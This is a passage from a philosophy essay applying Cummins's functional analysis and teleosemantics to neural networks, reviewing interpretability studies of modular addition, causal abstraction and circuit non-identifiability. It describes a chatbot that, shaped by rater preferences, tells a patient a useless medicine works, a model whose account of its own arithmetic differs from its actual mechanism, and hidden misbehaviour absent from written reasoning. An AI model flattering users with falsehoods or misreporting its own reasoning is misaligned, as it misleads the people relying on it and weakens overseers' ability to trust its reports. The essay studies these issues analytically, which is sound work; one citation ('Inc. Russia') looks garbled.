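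Hurshman objects that engineers can't give functions to parts they know nothing about. The reply uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the minerals plausibly had the function of forming plates. Similarly, a part of a chatbot could have the function of carrying information about capital cities even if no one knows the part exists.

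This proposal suits researchers who examine a network to find out why it fails at the job people now use it for, and who care less about what happened in training. But the proposal is also supposed to explain malfunction, and it has the same difficulty as Cummins's account, because a part that contributes nothing has no function to fail at. Under the proposal, a part malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution, but Garson's argument about hearts suggests that what counts as characteristic depends on what the part did in the past. If training never produced a part that tracks the facts, the chatbot may fail at its job without any of its parts malfunctioning.

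The content of a state would also depend on who currently uses the network. If one company uses a network to answer questions and another uses a copy to write convincing lies, the same state might represent capital cities in the first and what readers will believe in the second. Since these functions depend on people's intentions, they can't explain where content originally comes from, though that may not matter for practical work such as repairing a chatbot.

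The difference between reward and intention matters most when we ask whether a model is being honest. In the forum essay *Teleosemantics*, Abram Demski identifies a symbol's meaning with what something has optimised it to reflect accurately. A map and a city match each other equally well, but the map is about the city because the mapmaker adjusted it to fit the city. If training has adjusted a chatbot's answers to please its raters rather than to fit the facts, it isn't clear that the answers are about the facts in Demski's sense.

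Demski considers a more general form of this worry. An agent that chose all its words for their consequences would never choose them for accuracy, so its words would apparently mean nothing. He doesn't accept this conclusion, because such an agent could still reliably aim for accuracy in some situations. He also gives up the idea that an utterance has only one meaning, and distinguishes what the speaker wants the audience to believe, what information the speaker is trying to represent, and what the words mean in the wider community.

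These distinctions help in judging a chatbot that, because raters preferred encouraging answers, tells a patient that a useless medicine works. The sentence is false by the standards of English, as Grindrod's account implies. Whether it is also a lie depends on whether the chatbot has some state that represents the medicine as useless. If its states represent only what raters believe or like to hear, it has told the patient something false without having a contrary belief to hide.

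## What Cummins's method finds inside a neural network

To find out whether a chatbot has a state that represents a medicine as useless, we have to look inside its network. Cummins's 1975 account of functions suggests how. We choose something the network can do, break that ability into simpler ones, and look for parts that have them. The analysis would be the same if chance had produced the weights instead of training, so it doesn't matter here whether training is a kind of selection.

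Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as dividing a network into components and then working out the functional role of each. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) treats Cummins's functional analysis as a method of reverse engineering, and adds that the analyst has to specify the order in which the system exercises the simpler capacities. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that explaining a trained system piecemeal doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that AI researchers should look for its functional organisation using strategies from the life sciences.

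Cummins starts from an ability rather than a list of parts. This helps with neural networks because their obvious parts, single neurons and weights, often have no clear role, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as components that interact across a network's layers to produce some behaviour.

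### A network that adds with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network does addition modulo 113. Here the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network is a transformer, the type behind most modern language models, but it has only one layer, with 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but still got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right.

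The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113, so that the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*. The network's first stage stores the sine and cosine of this angle, and later stages combine them with the sine and cosine for *b*, using two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
- sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

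The last stage compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

This equals 1, the highest value a cosine can have, when *c* is the right answer.

For 100 + 20 with *k* = 14, ignoring whole turns, 100 becomes 44/113 of a turn and 20 becomes 54/113. These add up to 98/113, which is exactly the angle for 7, so the cosine of the difference is 1. But the angle for 15 is 97/113, only 1/113 less, so the cosine for 15 is also very nearly 1. The network distinguishes the two answers by adding up the cosines for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the answer 7 scores 5 and the answer 15 scores about 1.4.

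To find these quantities in the network, Nanda and colleagues took weighted sums of the neurons' activations. For *k* = 14, one sum is close to 44.1 × cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and another to 44.1 × sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)). There are ten sums, two for each value of *k*, and the formulas account for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in each. Matching the sums to these formulas extends Cummins's kind of interpretation from a machine's keys and display to the steps in between.

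Nanda and colleagues then tested the interpretation by changing the network. Replacing 433 of the neurons with the formulas that approximate them raised the network's error by only 3 per cent and didn't reduce its accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten weighted sums and left the rest of the neurons' activity alone, the error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get if it assigned equal probability to all 113 answers.

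This analysis is interesting by Cummins's measures because multiplying waves is quite unlike adding whole numbers, and the parts produce a sum only because of how they fit together. It also supports his view that systems built differently can share an explanation. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) reports the same method of adding in a recurrent network, which takes in its input one step at a time.

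Once Nanda and colleagues knew how the finished network added, they could look for the same mechanism in earlier versions of it. They found that the mechanism had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network did well on new sums. For thousands of passes the network contained both this mechanism and its memorised answers. Its performance on new sums improved suddenly as training removed the memorised answers.

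Multiplication modulo a prime number seemed harder to explain, because earlier studies had found that networks trained on it used all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this result came from analysing the network with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the corresponding tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding logarithms, much as a slide rule does. For example, 4 is 2² and 8 is 2³, so their product is 2⁵, or 32, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. The answer modulo 11 is therefore 10.

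Cummins had trouble with a similar case, an adding machine that multiplies if we read each numeral *n* as 2 to the power *n*. The reader has to do that conversion, whereas this network takes in and returns ordinary numbers. It does the conversion itself, so we can credit it with multiplying.

A language model can learn to add even though nobody trains it only to do that. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found that it adds two-digit numbers along two paths at once, one giving the rough size of the sum and the other its exact last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path gives an estimate between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, so the sum must be 95. When someone asks the model how it does arithmetic, it describes a different method, as Inc. Russia reported.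 Its description is therefore a poor guide to what its parts do, and its ability to produce that description also needs explaining.

### When the interpretation does the work

Cummins couldn't say what makes an interpretation direct, meaning one in which the machine does the calculating rather than the person interpreting it. This is a practical problem for researchers who study neural networks.

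Interpretability researchers demand more than Cummins did. His equation for the adding machine only compares inputs with outputs, whereas they also check the steps in between by changing them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its account of what it takes to carry out a computation on this idea, called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching state in the network.

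Suppose a network sees four items in two pairs and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. For A, A, B, C the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. We suspect that some state in the network records whether the first pair matches. To test this, we run the network on A, D, B, C, copy that state, and put it into the original run. If we are right, the network should now answer yes, because the copied state records a mismatch and the second pair doesn't match either. Researchers score an interpretation by how often such swaps have the predicted effect.

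Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test cannot distinguish between algorithms for the same task if the mapping between network and algorithm can be as complicated as we like. Any algorithm for the task then maps perfectly onto any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has some state that would produce each possible output. They argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions.

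Their experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't giving. The researchers tried to map it onto language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, using a second neural network to do the mapping. Only the larger models had learned the task. Yet the swaps had the predicted effect 100 per cent of the time in untrained models with random weights. On the task with four items, an untrained network scored over 80 per cent.

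This is possible because an untrained network scrambles a sentence but keeps the information in it. A powerful enough mapping can compute the answer from the scrambled state, then select another state that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. Cummins called it cheating to build the calculation into the interpretation. The researchers did so deliberately to show that the usual test doesn't detect it.

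The most common remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can combine activations in weighted sums but can't do much calculating. The ten sums in the modular addition network are linear mappings. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score for linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as it should. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear mapping may perform some of the computation itself. There is also evidence that networks store some information in ways that no linear mapping can read. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear restriction but admit that they can't justify it formally.

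Allowing only linear mappings would not solve Cummins's whole problem either, because reading an adding machine's display as 2π times the number shown is a linear mapping, and he wanted to exclude that too.

A second remedy is to require the mapping to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it did badly. This seems a better test of directness, because a mapping that has only memorised the answers will fail when the names change, however it is built. The formulas for modular addition do well by this standard, because a handful covers all 12,769 sums. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) calls the existing standards ad hoc and instead proposes axioms that take into account how a network's parts fit together.

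### Thousands of explanations for one network

Even simple mappings can have too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

They first looked for circuits that still gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also took two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searched for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 mappings that passed the swapping test perfectly, including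 some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

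Some of this variety is not a problem for Cummins's theory. A network may have several circuits that could each do the same job, just as a body has two kidneys. Deleting everything outside a circuit shows what that circuit can do, but not how much the intact network relies on it.

The many readings of a single circuit are more troubling. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 1. Cummins can accept both readings, as he can with Shagrir's gate. But here we could also say that the neuron counts its true inputs, which explains why both readings fit. Some of the extra readings may therefore come from applying yes-or-no labels to states that vary by degree, though that wouldn't explain why two whole algorithms fit the same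 network.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject one explanation because it uses one more neuron than another. They suggest requiring that an explanation account for all of a network's states, and that researchers show by experiment that the parts it leaves out make no difference. They also consider giving up on a single right explanation and requiring only that an explanation help us predict and control the network. Cummins could accept that more easily than someone who wants to know what the network is really thinking.

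Similar disagreements have arisen over language models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that in 2024 and 2025 different teams mapped the concepts in the same model and got different results.

### How far the analysis has got

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless spent years trying to understand language models completely, by dividing them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had moved away from this aim over the past year, partly because developers increasingly need interpretability to investigate models that misbehave, and partly because models do more of their reasoning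 without writing it down. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems.

In autumn 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that in one model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity) have one main job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the claim in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. In Cummins's terms, a list of what the neurons respond to is only the start of an analysis, because most of the explanation lies in how they work together.

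A partial analysis can still support definite statements about functions. For example, certain neurons in the modular addition network have the function of computing cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), relative to an explanation of how the network adds. But we can't conclude that the network is *for* adding. Nanda and colleagues had no use for sums modulo 113 and trained it to study how networks learn, and we couldn't learn this from its weights.

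Cummins's method also can't show whether a wrong answer is accidental or deliberate. Suppose a network that adds numbers gives 8 for 100 + 20 but gets every other sum right. An analysis could trace the 8 to particular neurons and predict what would happen without them. It couldn't show whether the training had gone slightly wrong or the makers had planted the answer to catch anyone who copied their work, as mapmakers sometimes do by adding a fake street.
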